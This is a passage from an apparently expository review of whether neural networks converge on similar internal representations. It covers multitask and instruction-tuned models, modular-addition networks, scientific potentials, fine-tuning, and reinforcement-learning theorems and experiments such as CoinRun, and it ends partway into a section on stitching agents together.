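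The most relevant evidence concerns instruction tuning, in which a model trains on many tasks phrased as requests, such as summarising a text or answering a question. One study of 25 models found that instruction tuning improved the match with the brain by 6% on average. A second study also found an improvement, but a third found no significant benefit when it compared models of the same size.

Other results in the review are mixed too. Fine-tuning on summaries of books made models more brain-like, but that is a single additional task. Fine-tuning on moral reasoning brought no consistent improvement. López-Cardona and colleagues conclude that the literature generally supports the link between more tasks and greater similarity to the brain, but they acknowledge that not all the evidence is positive.

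That conclusion seems slightly too favorable to the claim about tasks, because instruction tuning changes the training data and the style of a model's answers as well as the number of tasks. A better match with the brain also doesn't necessarily mean that models are becoming more alike, since each could predict brain activity through a different part of its representation.

### When tasks push towards separate modules

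The overlap argument assumes that one representation has to serve every task. But a network with spare capacity could keep separate modules and use whichever one the current task needs. A new task would then add a module without restricting the existing ones. For example, a network could arrange animals by appearance in one module and by ancestry in another.

Whether this happens may depend on whether the network has to perform the tasks at the same time. In many earlier models of decision-making in the brain, a cue told the network which task to perform, and it could ignore the others. Vafidis and colleagues argue that such networks usually don't develop disentangled representations, because the tasks never constrain the representation at the same time. By their analysis, the resources needed for the cued approach also grow with the number of tasks and exponentially with the number of factors,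 while those needed for a shared map grow only in proportion to the number of factors. This puts strong pressure on small networks to use a shared map, but a large network may have enough capacity for separate modules.

The city models mostly used one shared map across tasks, even though they answered only one question at a time and could have kept a separate map for each task. Park found that the name of the task at the start of a line had almost no effect on how a model represented a city.

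#### New cities that didn't join the map

A second experiment found a separation that did not show up in the similarity scores. Park invented 100 cities in the Atlantic Ocean, called them Atlantis, and taught them to a model that had already learned all seven tasks. The new training data contained 100,000 lines about Atlantis from a single task, mixed with some of the old data so that the model wouldn't lose what it had learned. If the model used one map for all seven tasks, learning the new cities' locations through one task should have let it answer questions about them in the others.

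This worked well with the angle task. With the distance task, the model learned the distances but could hardly use the new cities in other tasks. Distance had also produced the most unusual representations when Park trained models on single tasks. More generally, the similarity between two single-task models partly predicted how much learning about Atlantis through one task helped with the other. Park calls tasks like distance "divergent".

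Combining tasks didn't solve the problem. Park expected a model that learned Atlantis through two tasks to do about as well as one that learned it through the better of the two alone. When one of the tasks was distance, the model did worse than expected. A coordinate readout fitted to the old cities also misplaced the new ones, with errors nearly ten times as large as when the model had learned Atlantis through other tasks.

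One map gives the right answer to every question, so the tasks were compatible. The conflict came from how training changed the network. Park suggests that learning new cities through the distance task stores them in directions of activity that the other tasks don't use, but calls the evidence correlational and doesn't identify the mechanism.

This matters for convergence because CKA compares how networks represent what they have already learned. Two networks with very similar maps might still store new information in different places, depending on which task they learn it from.

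Limited capacity doesn't seem to be the cause. A model with about four times as many parameters had the same difficulty with the distance task. When Park included the Atlantis cities in the training data from the beginning, the model placed them on the map as accurately as any others.

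## What the principle predicts for narrow and specialised systems

A narrow system is trained for a single task or a small family of tasks. The task may be easy, such as telling two shapes apart, or hard, such as predicting a protein's folded structure from its amino acid sequence. The multitask hypothesis gives no reason to expect two narrow systems to develop similar representations, but the contravariance principle gives one if they share a hard task.

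### Easy tasks, hard tasks and shortcuts

The contravariance principle predicts that networks trained to tell two shapes apart will form varied representations, while protein models will form similar ones if their task leaves only a few similar solutions. Each kind of network can do only its own task, but that doesn't affect these predictions.

Huh and colleagues limit their argument to systems that perform well on many tasks. Their examples of systems outside that limit are a protein model and a lane-following car, which share no task and each have too few tasks to push them towards general knowledge of the world. Huh and colleagues write that for a special purpose there may be shortcuts, or even effective representations "detached from reality". Such shortcuts might be more efficient, and they expect them to matter more if limits on energy or computing power hold back further scaling.

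The exception to convergence applies to systems with different purposes. Two lane-following systems share a purpose, so they could still converge, perhaps on the same shortcut, such as tracking painted lines and ignoring everything else. Similarity between two specialised systems therefore isn't evidence that either one represents the world accurately.

Nobody can test the example of the protein model and the car directly, because measures of alignment need identical inputs or matched pairs, such as pictures with captions, and there is no natural way to match proteins with road scenes. The closest evidence comes from networks with the same inputs but different tasks. Networks that named the shape in a set of images had almost nothing in common with networks that named the digit in the same images, and the single-task city models arranged the same cities differently.

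### Networks that do modular arithmetic

Modular addition gives the remainder when $a+b$ is divided by $n$. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 9 + 5 = 2. Small networks can learn this task, and researchers can often work out what method a trained network uses, so it has become a standard test of whether networks find the same solution.

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) recount how evidence seemed to build against the idea that networks learn a single solution. Neel Nanda and colleagues had found that small transformers do modular addition by placing the numbers on circles and adding their angles. In 2023 Bilal Chughtai and colleagues proposed that one general algorithm covers modular addition and other "groups", such as the ways of reordering a list. But a later team examined networks trained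 on reorderings under identical conditions and inferred a different algorithm. Ziqian Zhong and colleagues also reported in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) that networks use two different methods for modular addition, sometimes both in the same network.

On a 12-hour face, 3 sits at 90 degrees and 5 at 150 degrees. The "clock" method adds the angles to get 240 degrees, which is the position of 8. The "pizza" method adds the two positions as arrows from the centre, which gives an arrow at 120 degrees, halfway between them. The arrows for 2 and 8 point in opposite directions and cancel, so a pizza network needs other circles to add those two numbers.

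#### Two methods or one

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, found that the clock and pizza methods are much closer than they seemed. They trained hundreds of networks to add modulo 59 and analysed models released by Zhong and colleagues. In the first layer, supposed clock networks added arrows, as pizza networks did. Both kinds arranged the pairs of numbers in a flat disc, and two dimensions captured over 99% of the variation within each group of units examined.

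In the one design that differed, the network received the two numbers side by side, without first adding their representations. It arranged the pairs on a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut, which took four dimensions. A linear map can flatten the torus into the disc, but no linear map can reverse this. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that networks learn either one universal shape or a flattened version of it.

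An apparent difference between addition and multiplication also turned out to depend on the description. Earlier work had reported that networks trained on modular multiplication use all frequencies, unlike networks trained on addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this difference to the order in which researchers had listed the numbers. If the numbers are listed as successive powers of a suitable base, multiplying them means adding their exponents, so multiplication becomes addition on a circle.

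#### Same shape, different neighbours

These results make the methods look more alike, but the representations can still differ by the usual measures. A network can go round the circle at different speeds, called frequencies. In addition modulo 5, the numbers appear in the order 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 at frequency 1 and 0, 3, 1, 4, 2 at frequency 2. Both arrangements are regular pentagons, but 0 lies next to 1 and 4 in the first and next to 2 and 3 in the second. If one network used only frequency 1 and another only frequency 2, their neighbour score with two neighbours would be 0, and so would their CKA. No affine map could turn one representation into the other.

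Networks generally use several frequencies, because a single one separates right answers from wrong ones poorly. McCracken and colleagues show that the number needed grows only with the logarithm of $n$. Each frequency narrows the answer to a set of candidates, and the network combines the sets. For example, if a number below 91 has a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. The networks do something similar with approximate sets, and McCracken and colleagues argue that this one abstract algorithm covers all the earlier interpretations of modular addition.

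The algorithm doesn't specify which frequencies to use. For addition modulo 59 there are 29, and if two networks each use $k$ of them equally strongly, their CKA is the share that they have in common. With frequencies chosen at random, the average is $k/29$. The table applies this to idealised first layers:

| Two networks that add modulo 59 | Linear CKA |
|---|---|
| Disc and torus, same single frequency | 0.71 |
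| Two discs, different single frequencies | 0 |
| Five random frequencies each | 0.17 on average |
| All 29 frequencies each | 1 |

Trained networks do vary in this way. Networks trained on group multiplication use different building blocks, the group's equivalent of frequencies, from one random start to the next, and *Math for AI safety* (2026) lists the reason as an open problem. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) proves that, in one simplified setting, a given unit is equally likely to end up with any of the non-trivial building blocks, because the random starting weights are not biased towards any of them and training preserves that symmetry.

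Even the outputs can differ, since networks can choose the same right answer but score the wrong ones differently. In *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), networks learned to add modulo 31 from the same training examples but different starting weights. Their scores for all possible answers had a correlation of only 0.446 between networks, and changing the learning rule made little difference.

So the prediction of variety holds for representations, although the underlying method is much the same. These studies don't show that the task's easiness caused the variety, because they didn't compare modular addition with a harder task under the same conditions. The method also appears outside narrow networks. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes research on Llama-3.1-8B, a general language model, which uses one addition mechanism for ordinary sums and for questions such as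 which month comes six months after August. That mechanism also combines several circles. On a circle that repeats every 5, for example, 14 has the same position as 4, 9 and 19, but a circle that repeats every 20 separates them.

### When an easy task leaves nothing free

An easy task can also have solutions that all have similar representations. Suppose a linear network with one hidden unit must output an object's size. The unit's activation must equal that size, up to a shift and a change of scale, so any two solutions are affinely equivalent and axis-aligned.

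Adding spare units would create that room. The earlier count for linear networks shows that an affine map can remove every difference when there is one task and one unit, but that ten tasks and 20 units leave 800 free directions. The easier task constrains its network more because that network has no spare capacity.

The same thing happens in networks trained on modular addition. McCracken and colleagues describe earlier work in which simple networks with one hidden layer learned all the available frequencies. Such networks cannot differ in which frequencies they learn, and if they used all of them equally strongly, their CKA would be 1. Adding layers, or letting the network learn its own representation of the input numbers, reduced the number of frequencies learned, so networks could differ in which ones they used. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) likewise treats a two-dimensional circle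 as the regular outcome of training on modular addition, even though a well-known theory of classifiers predicts that the answers will spread out in as many dimensions as possible.

So a narrow task alone doesn't predict varied representations. Variety depends on how much of a network's capacity the task leaves unconstrained, and on whether something else, such as a penalty on large weights, constrains that capacity. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, for instance, image networks trained without such a penalty differed more just before their last linear map than in their outputs. Adding the penalty removed the extra difference. The smallest networks that solve a task can also differ from one another. For XOR, they fall into two dissimilar families.

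### Models of molecules, materials and proteins

Scientific models offer the best available test of the principle on narrow, hard tasks. Many are interatomic potentials, networks that predict the energy of a group of atoms and the forces between them from the atoms' types and positions. Chemists otherwise obtain these values from computationally intensive quantum-mechanical calculations. The models' task is narrow, although their inputs may cover much of chemistry.

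In *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models*, Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins, including a few general language models. They measured similarity mainly with a form of CKA that counts only pairs of inputs that are close neighbours in both models. Among models that predict the energy of materials, those with smaller errors were more similar to the most accurate model, UMA Medium. Less accurate models tended to differ from one another.

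This comparison fits Cao and Yamins's definition of difficulty unusually well, because a model that meets a strict limit on error also meets any looser one, so the tasks are nested. But the models also differ in architecture, size and training data. Training data is a particular concern, since models trained on the same dataset resembled each other more than models of the same design trained on different data. UMA Medium was trained on the collection that supplied the test materials, so other models trained on it could be both more accurate and more like UMA for that reason alone. Edamadaka and colleagues saw the same trend within families of models, which makes shared training data less likely to be the whole explanation.

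Models that read protein sequences and models that read three-dimensional protein structures were nearly twice as similar as the best comparable pairs for small molecules. Edamadaka and colleagues link this to evidence that sequence models implicitly learn the rules of folding. However, the models have different training tasks, so the result is more about sharing a subject than sharing a task.

*From Plato to Aristotle* also raises the possibility that the agreement comes from family relationships. Each of the 50,000 structures has 25 neighbours, which may be close evolutionary relatives with similar sequences and structures. Two models could then agree by recognising families, even if they represented folding differently. Edamadaka and colleagues also didn't correct their scores for chance agreement.

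#### Accurate models that differ

A second comparison found much less agreement. In *Comparing the latent features of universal machine-learning interatomic potentials*, Chorna, Tisi and colleagues (2025) examined four potentials of comparable accuracy that differ in architecture and training data. They tried to reconstruct one model's units from weighted sums of another's, an approximate test of affine equivalence. An error of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and an error of 1 means the other model's units were no help.

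The average error was 0.66, equivalent to missing roughly 44% of the variation. Fitting a separate map for each small neighbourhood lowered the error to 0.37, so nonlinear distortion accounted for part of the difference. Models of one design trained separately on different datasets were closer to each other, with average errors of 0.31 and 0.12.

Chorna and colleagues don't find the differences surprising, because a model could store the energy in one feature and use the others for unrelated aspects of the structure. Their four models have between 128 and 512 features in the layer they compared. Predicting energies across most of the periodic table is hard, but the output is one number per structure, plus the forces that follow from it, so the task can leave much of the last layer unconstrained.

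Edamadaka and colleagues found that MACE-OFF, a potential trained on organic molecules, predicts the energy of small molecules accurately, but its representations have little in common with those of other strong models. They suggest it has learned a solution that works for a limited range of chemistry. This looks like the kind of specialist Huh and colleagues had in mind.

Chorna and colleagues compared MACE-OFF with a model of the same family trained on materials. On organic structures, the materials model's units could reconstruct MACE-OFF's almost perfectly, with an error of 0.02, while reconstructing the materials model's units from MACE-OFF's gave an error of 0.36. So MACE-OFF seems to carry part of the broader model's information, arranged differently. The evidence doesn't suggest that its representation is detached from reality.

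#### Conflicting results for the same models

Li and Walsh (2025), in *Platonic representation of foundation machine learning interatomic potentials*, studied seven potentials and found that each had its own internal coordinates. When Li and Walsh described every atom by its relation to a shared set of reference atoms, the models showed a consistent geometry. This supports the idea that the models share an organisation of chemistry, although describing atoms this way removes some of the differences between models.

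*From Plato to Aristotle* points out a direct conflict with Edamadaka and colleagues, who found strong alignment between some versions of a potential called Orb and the MACE family. Li and Walsh found almost no overlap between the neighbours that Orb and MACE assign to the same atoms. Edamadaka and colleagues averaged over all the atoms in a structure, while Li and Walsh compared single atoms in crystals. The models might agree about which materials are similar but disagree about which atoms are, although nobody has yet compared both measures on the same samples.

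In astronomy, *The Platonic Universe* reports that models' representations of galaxies generally become more similar as the models get larger, based on images and spectra from several telescopes and surveys. Some of these models were built for astronomy and others for general use, so the trend doesn't show how specialised models behave on their own. A follow-up of the same title by Borrell, Dillmann and colleagues proposes checking representations against the physical quantities that astronomers already use. This would help to distinguish models that represent the same physical properties of galaxies from models that rely on the same shortcut.

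#### Outside the training domain

Models that perform badly can also have similar representations. Edamadaka and colleagues tested models trained mainly on materials on a set of large, complex molecules. Nearly all of them performed badly, yet their representations carried almost the same information. By global measures, the representations appeared more similar than they had on familiar materials, although their local neighbourhoods agreed less. The models now grouped by architecture, whereas on familiar materials they had grouped by training data.

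Edamadaka and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar inputs push the models onto a common representation that omits important chemistry. The resemblance comes from what the models' designs do by default. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found something similar in language models, with an average CKA of 0.864 for untrained models and 0.612 for trained ones. Training on a demanding task made the models less alike, at least by this measure. Studies of specialised models therefore need untrained models as a baseline, and should report accuracy on the same inputs used to measure alignment.

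### Narrowing a broad model

Researchers can also study narrow systems by fine-tuning a broad model, which means continuing to train it on one task. If having many tasks had constrained the model's representation, training on only one should allow it to change. But it would not have to change, because a representation that worked for many tasks may already work for the remaining one.

Huh and colleagues found that CLIP models, a family of vision models trained to match pictures with captions, were more similar to language models than other vision models were. Fine-tuning them to classify ImageNet pictures reduced the similarity. This fits the multitask hypothesis, but a simpler explanation is that fine-tuning replaced captions with category labels and so removed the language that had linked the two kinds of model. Separating these explanations would require fine-tuning CLIP on a narrow set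 of captions.

Fine-tuning changes some layers of a language model more than others. *RECALL* (2025) compares copies of one model after fine-tuning on different tasks, such as judging the sentiment of film reviews and answering questions about a passage. The copies' shallow layers stayed fairly similar, while their deeper layers diverged considerably. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) likewise reports that most shallow layers barely changed from the original model.

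How much fine-tuning appears to change a model also depends on the measure. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) covers four fine-tuning tasks, including school mathematics and the use of software tools. The activity of the fine-tuned models kept a cosine similarity above 0.96 with the original, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. The paper also compares the models using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activity down into a small number of active features from a large dictionary. By that measure, similarity fell as low as 0.557. A few strong directions that every input shares could keep the first score high while finer distinctions change. But small shifts in activity can switch features on or off, so the second score may exaggerate the change.

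Fine-tuning on a narrow task does not always cause drift. Chorna and colleagues fine-tuned a general potential on about 4,000 structures of one battery material, using four different procedures. All four fine-tuned models remained very close to the original, while a model trained from scratch on the same data differed more. The fine-tuned models' similarity came from the earlier training, so it is not evidence that the narrow task required it.

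### Predictions still without a direct test

The evidence supports weak versions of two predictions. Systems that solve an easy task can have very different representations, and specialists trained on unrelated tasks can have little in common even when they receive the same inputs. Evidence is mixed for the third prediction, that specialists trained on the same hard task will have similar representations. More accurate potentials are more alike by one measure, but models of comparable accuracy differ substantially by another.

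None of these studies compares easy and hard narrow tasks while holding everything else fixed. One could train many copies of a single potential on the same data from different random starts, then compare copies trained to a strict error limit with copies trained to a loose one. Repeating this with larger and smaller networks would show how much of the variety in their representations comes from spare capacity.

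Huh and colleagues' suggestion about shortcuts also remains untested. Testing it would require a specialist that outperforms general models on its own task because it ignores structure that those models represent. A drop in alignment after fine-tuning isn't enough evidence, since a model can lose general knowledge without benefiting from the loss.

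## What the principle predicts for systems trained by reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment and receives a numerical reward that depends on what happens. Training adjusts the agent to collect more reward over time, without showing it the correct actions.

It is unclear whether two agents trained by reinforcement learning should form similar representations. Many of their tasks are hard, which by Cao and Yamins's reasoning should leave few solutions. But a reward is a single number, and an agent can sometimes get a high reward with very little information about its surroundings, just as a thermostat can keep a room at 20 degrees without any information about the furniture. An agent that must be ready to pursue any of a thousand goals needs far more information. Several theorems formalize this difference, but most of them concern the information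 an observer could extract from an agent, which the agent could store in many forms.

### A grid world with one goal or 25

For example, an agent might navigate a five-by-five grid. At each step it can move one cell north, south, east or west, or stop. It earns a reward for reaching the north-east corner by a shortest path and stopping there.

Agent A goes north until it reaches the top row and then goes east. It needs only three internal states: "below the top row", "in the top row" and "at the goal". Agent B goes east until it reaches the right-hand column and then goes north, so it needs "left of the right-hand column", "in the right-hand column" and "at the goal". Both agents are optimal, and neither would work with fewer states. Yet if each has one unit per state, the linear CKA between their representations over the 25 cells is only 0.08.

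If any cell can be the goal, and the agent learns which one only after it has registered its own position, it can no longer treat any two cells alike. An agent that confused two cells would fail whenever one of them was the goal, because it has to stop in that cell and keep moving in the other. Every successful agent therefore needs 25 distinct states.

The extra goals determine which cells the agents must tell apart, but successful agents can still differ in which cells they represent as similar. Agent C might represent each cell by its row and column numbers, while agent D has a separate unit for each cell. A lookup table converts either code into the other, but the linear CKA between them is 0.29. Another agent could use C's coordinates but assign them to the cells at random. It would distinguish the same 25 cells, but its neighbour score with C would be around chance.

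The timing of the goal also matters, because an agent that learns the goal first can keep only the information relevant to it and may never need all 25 states at once.

### What a single reward requires

Some agents plan with a learned model of their environment, which predicts what each action will lead to. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, asked how accurate such a model has to be. The value of a state is the total reward that an agent can expect from there on, with later rewards counting for less. To plan, an agent takes its current estimate $v$ of every state's value and improves it by looking one step ahead:

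$$(\mathcal{T}_\pi v)(s)=\mathbb{E}\big[r+\gamma\,v(s')\big].$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent's policy, the rule by which it picks actions, $r$ is the immediate reward, $s'$ is the next state, and $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that discounts future rewards. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of value functions if they produce the same updates for all of them. An agent that uses only those policies and value functions could swap one model for the other without changing its planning.

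In the grid with one goal, a cell's value depends only on its distance from the goal. If a model predicts the wrong next cell, but that cell is as far from the goal as the correct one, the model still gets the value right, so many inaccurate models pass this test.

Adding policies or value functions never enlarges the set of equivalent models, just as adding a task never enlarges the overlap in Huh and colleagues' argument. Grimm and colleagues also proved an upper bound on the set's dimension. A complete model of the grid has 3,000 free numbers, because for each of the five actions in each of the 25 cells, it needs a probability for every possible next cell, and those probabilities must add up to 1. If the model has to be right about all five actions, each added goal lowers the bound by 125 dimensions. The bound reaches zero when every cell is a possible goal, leaving only the true model.

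This works because each goal in the grid gives a value function that isn't a weighted sum of the others. Adding any number of functions that are weighted sums of existing ones rules out nothing more. The number of goals is therefore a poor guide to how much an agent has to know, unless the goals are different enough.

Grimm and colleagues recommend models that leave out whatever doesn't affect the agent's values, especially when the agent has little capacity. They show that fitting a model to predict every transition as well as possible can miss a value-equivalent model that the agent could have represented. They also argue that the same principle underlies the success of MuZero, a DeepMind program that plays board games and video games with a learned model. If they are right, efficient agents with different rewards should model different parts of the same environment. But their theorem restricts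 only a model's predictions, not the activity that produces them.

A single reward still requires some information about the environment. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, calculated how much. They imagine an observer who knows nothing about an environment with $n$ states and $m$ actions and who then learns which policy is optimal in it. There are $m^n$ policies that always take the same action in a given state. By symmetry, each is optimal in an equally large share of all possible environments, so learning which one is optimal narrows the possibilities to one part in $m^n$. That amounts to

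$$\log_2 m^n = n\log_2 m\ \text{bits}.$$

With 25 states and five actions, this is 58 bits. The calculation leaves out rare exceptions such as the grid itself, which has several optimal policies. The result holds for any reward that varies between states. Two agents with different rewards therefore carry the same amount of information about their environment, but it need not be the same information. Harwood and colleagues make no claim about how an agent stores that information.

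### What many goals require

#### The Gooder Regulator theorem

The idea that success requires a model goes back at least to 1970, when Roger Conant and Ross Ashby claimed in a paper that every good regulator of a system must be a model of it. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), John Wentworth called that paper's title and summary perhaps the most misleading in mathematics. Under Conant and Ashby's definition, a regulator counts as a model if its output depends only on the system's state, so a device that copies its input qualifies.

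Wentworth's replacement is known as the Gooder Regulator theorem. A regulator receives some data about a system and stores part of what it has learned. Later data determine which "game" it is playing, meaning which actions pay off, and the regulator then acts. The theorem has four conditions:

- the regulator acts optimally
- the data arrive in at least two rounds, so the regulator has to remember something from the first
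- the regulator stores as little information as possible
- whenever two first observations imply different probabilities for the state of the system, at least one possible game calls for different actions

The proof compares pairs of first observations. If two observations imply the same probabilities, the best strategy after either one is the same in every game, so a regulator that stores as little as possible uses the same memory state for both. If they imply different probabilities, some game requires different actions after each, so the regulator needs a different state for each. Its memory therefore has exactly one state for each set of probabilities.

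The agent that registers its position before learning its goal is a simple case, with one memory state per cell. This result concerns what is inside the agent, unlike most of the results on many goals. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2025) makes the same distinction, noting that earlier versions of the theorem describe only behaviour and imply nothing about structure. But Wentworth points out that the regulator can still encode the probabilities in any way, so agents C and D both satisfy the theorem. The condition on storage is also hard to meet, because ordinary training doesn't usually penalise an agent for remembering more than it needs.

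#### Agents that adapt to changed conditions

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) considers changes in the environment instead of the goal. The agent makes a decision based on some observations. It must still decide well after a wide range of interventions, such as fixing a variable at one value or shifting it, and it is told which intervention has occurred.

Richens and Everitt's proof recovers the agent's knowledge from the points at which its decisions change. For example, an agent might need to carry an umbrella whenever the chance of rain exceeds 30%. An observer tells it that rain will be forced with probability $p$ and that the weather will otherwise follow its usual course. If the agent starts carrying the umbrella when $p$ reaches 0.125, the usual chance of rain $q$ must satisfy $0.125+0.875q=0.3$, which gives 20%. They show that, for almost all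 such decision problems, enough of these tests reveal which variables cause which, and with what probabilities, among all the variables that affect the outcome. If the agent is only nearly optimal, the recovered causal model is approximate.

The theorem covers only decisions that don't affect the environment, such as carrying an umbrella, which doesn't change the weather. This excludes ordinary reinforcement learning, where actions change what happens next. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later extension to decisions that do affect the environment.

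#### Agents that pursue long goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) addresses ordinary reinforcement learning directly. It assumes that the environment has fixed rules and a finite number of states, and that the agent can see which state it is in and can get from any state to any other. It also assumes that, for every goal of at most $n$ sequential steps, the agent's chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance.

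Imagine that one cell of the grid is icy, so that a step north from it works only 70% of the time. An observer who doesn't know this offers the agent a composite goal: attempt the step 100 times and either succeed at most 50 times or succeed more than 50 times, committing to one of these at the start. A competent agent commits to "more than 50". As the observer raises the threshold, the agent's choice changes near 70, which reveals the probability. Repeating this for every state and action recovers the whole model, with an error of at most

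$$\left|\hat{P}-P\right|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

for a transition with probability $P$. For the icy cell, an agent with $\delta=0.1$ and goals of 101 steps gives an error of at most 0.07. With 10,001 steps, the limit is 0.007. Even an agent that usually fails must contain an accurate model if its goals are long enough and it still does reasonably well compared with the best possible agent.

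By contrast, Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can recover any part of a world model from an agent that is optimal only for goals it must reach on its next step. Such an agent doesn't need a world model, so the length of the goals matters to the result as much as their number.

They also tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. As the agents learned to handle longer goals, the recovered model became more accurate, at about the rate the theorem predicts. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's condition, but good average performance was enough for this result.

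If two agents meet the conditions in the same environment, an observer would recover nearly the same model from both, regardless of their architecture or training. This is a strong form of agreement, but the observer recovers the model from the agents' choices, not their internal activity. A lookup table that listed a good action for every situation and goal would also satisfy the theorem's conditions, although it represents nothing in the way that a planning network does. Richens and colleagues caution that they prove only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses one to plan.

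#### Two agents with the same tests

The theorem closest to the contravariance principle comes from Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*. Nayebi replaces good performance on every goal with good average performance, and allows agents that choose partly at random and can't see the full state of the environment. (*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) likewise extends the result on long goals.)

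In Nayebi's set-up, an agent has observed some history and must bet on whether an event will follow a given series of actions. Regret measures how far its chance of winning falls short of the best possible, as a share of the best. If the event's probability differs from one half by a margin $m$, and the agent makes the wrong bet with probability $w$, then

$$\text{regret}=w\cdot\frac{4m}{1+2m}.$$

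If an event has an 80% chance of happening, an agent that bets against it one time in ten has a regret of 7.5%. Low regret therefore limits how often the agent can bet on the less likely outcome, unless the event's probability is close to 50%.

The formula also shows what the agent has to remember. Suppose two histories end with the same observation, but the event has an 80% chance after one and a 20% chance after the other. An agent whose memory merges the two must bet the same way after both, so its average regret is 37.5% however it bets. To do better, its memory has to distinguish the two histories.

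Nayebi's Corollary 5 applies this to two agents. Label each test for each history as "bet yes", "bet no" or "too close to call". The corollary has three conditions:

- both agents' regret approaches zero on the same tests
- neither agent's memory separates histories that have the same labels on every test
- whenever two histories have different labels, some test in the evaluation calls for confident, opposite bets on them

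To achieve low regret, each agent must distinguish all histories with different labels, and the condition on memory prevents it from making any other distinctions. Both agents must therefore sort histories into the same groups, so their memory states correspond one to one. Nayebi calls this an invertible recoding.

The result doesn't apply to the single-goal agents A and B because ties between actions violate the third condition. In 16 of the grid's 25 cells, north and east are equally good, so the task doesn't determine whether an agent should group those cells with the top row, the right-hand column or neither. Real environments often allow several equally good actions, so the condition could easily fail when there are few goals, and adding goals helps by breaking ties.

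In a blog post about *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi describes the corollary as the first formalization of the contravariance principle. It captures the idea that agents facing the same demands end up alike. But the proof doesn't depend on difficulty, and two minimal agents match whether the tests are many or few. Difficulty matters more for agents with spare memory. With one goal, such an agent could group the grid's cells in a vast number of ways, while 25 goals force it to separate them all.

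An invertible recoding is also a weak kind of similarity. The codes of agents C and D are invertible recodings of each other, and the code that assigns coordinates at random is an invertible recoding of both. Yamins and Nayebi acknowledge this limit and present their own theorems as the next step. In those theorems, the mapping is linear for minimal networks with common kinds of unit.

Even the information that the agents share depends on the questions they are tested on. Rain is the better bet whether its chance is 60% or 90%, so simple bets don't force an agent to represent the difference. Nayebi proves that different environments can call for identical bets on every test. The exact probabilities can be recovered only if the agent also has to choose between betting on the event and entering a lottery with known odds. The lottery odds at which it switches from one to the other then reveal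 the probability. Nayebi's results fit Vafidis and colleagues' account of supervised networks, in which the tasks determine how much of the world a learner has to represent.

### Agents trained from scratch

#### More levels of one game

CoinRun is a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to collect a coin at the end of each level. A program generates the levels at random, so researchers can choose how many different ones an agent trains on. Hilton and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding RL Vision*, trained an agent on a practically unlimited supply of levels and looked for features in its network that people could recognise. In the third of five image-processing layers, they found features that responded to coins, enemies, boxes and buzzsaws.

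Hilton and colleagues' diversity hypothesis holds that interpretable features tend to appear at a given level of abstraction if and only if the training data are varied enough at that level. CoinRun's levels vary the arrangement of objects but use only a few images for each object and a few simple rules. This would explain why they found clear features for objects but no clear features in the earlier or later layers.

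To test the idea, they trained two agents on each of seven numbers of levels. Two researchers then judged how many of eight features in each agent consistently picked out the same kind of object and affected the agent's predictions in a sensible way. The table gives averages for five of the seven conditions:

| Training levels | Unseen levels completed | Features judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|
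| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

All the agents completed over 99% of their training levels. The agent trained on 100 levels seemed to have memorised how long each level took, and its features focused on irrelevant objects in the background.

This is close to the kind of experiment needed to test contravariance. An agent that can play 100,000 levels can also play any 100 of them, so the tasks are nested in Cao and Yamins's sense. An agent trained on only 100 levels can rely on any background detail that happens to distinguish them, and different agents might well rely on different details. Training on more levels would rule out most of these shortcuts.

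But Hilton and colleagues measured whether people could interpret the features, not whether two agents had the same ones. Two agents could have equally clear features and arrange them differently, or share features that no one can interpret. The judgments were also noisy. For one agent trained on 100 levels, one researcher called 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other 8.75%. The researchers could sometimes guess how many levels an agent had trained on, and they stopped collecting judgments once they thought the trend was clear. They call the hypothesis "highly unproven". Since they trained two agents in every condition, computing the alignment within each pair would be an easy first test of convergence.

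Another experiment suggests that even the best-trained agent was far from minimal. Hilton and colleagues edited its weights to remove the feature that detected buzzsaws, and the share of levels it failed because of buzzsaws rose from 0.37% to 12.76%. When they instead made the buzzsaws invisible to the original agent, it failed 32.2% of levels for that reason, so the edited agent must have had other ways of detecting them. Different agents could have different backups of this kind.

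Adding levels doesn't add goals either. During training, the coin is always at the far end of the level, so an agent can succeed by running right instead of looking for the coin, and some agents learn to do this. Training on ten thousand more levels of the same kind wouldn't separate the two strategies, but adding one new goal at the left-hand end would.

*Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2021) describes a similar test on games with several players. The agents trained on between one and 10,000 levels. With more levels, they did better on unseen levels, and their scores on the training levels varied much less from agent to agent. This would be expected if variety removes unusual solutions. However, agents can earn the same score by different methods, and the study measured only behaviour.

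#### Exchanging parts between agents

The most direct evidence on separately trained agents comes from stitching. Researchers split each agent's network into an encoder, which turns images into a vector, and a controller, which turns the vector into actions. They then connect one agent's encoder to another's controller and test whether the combined network works.

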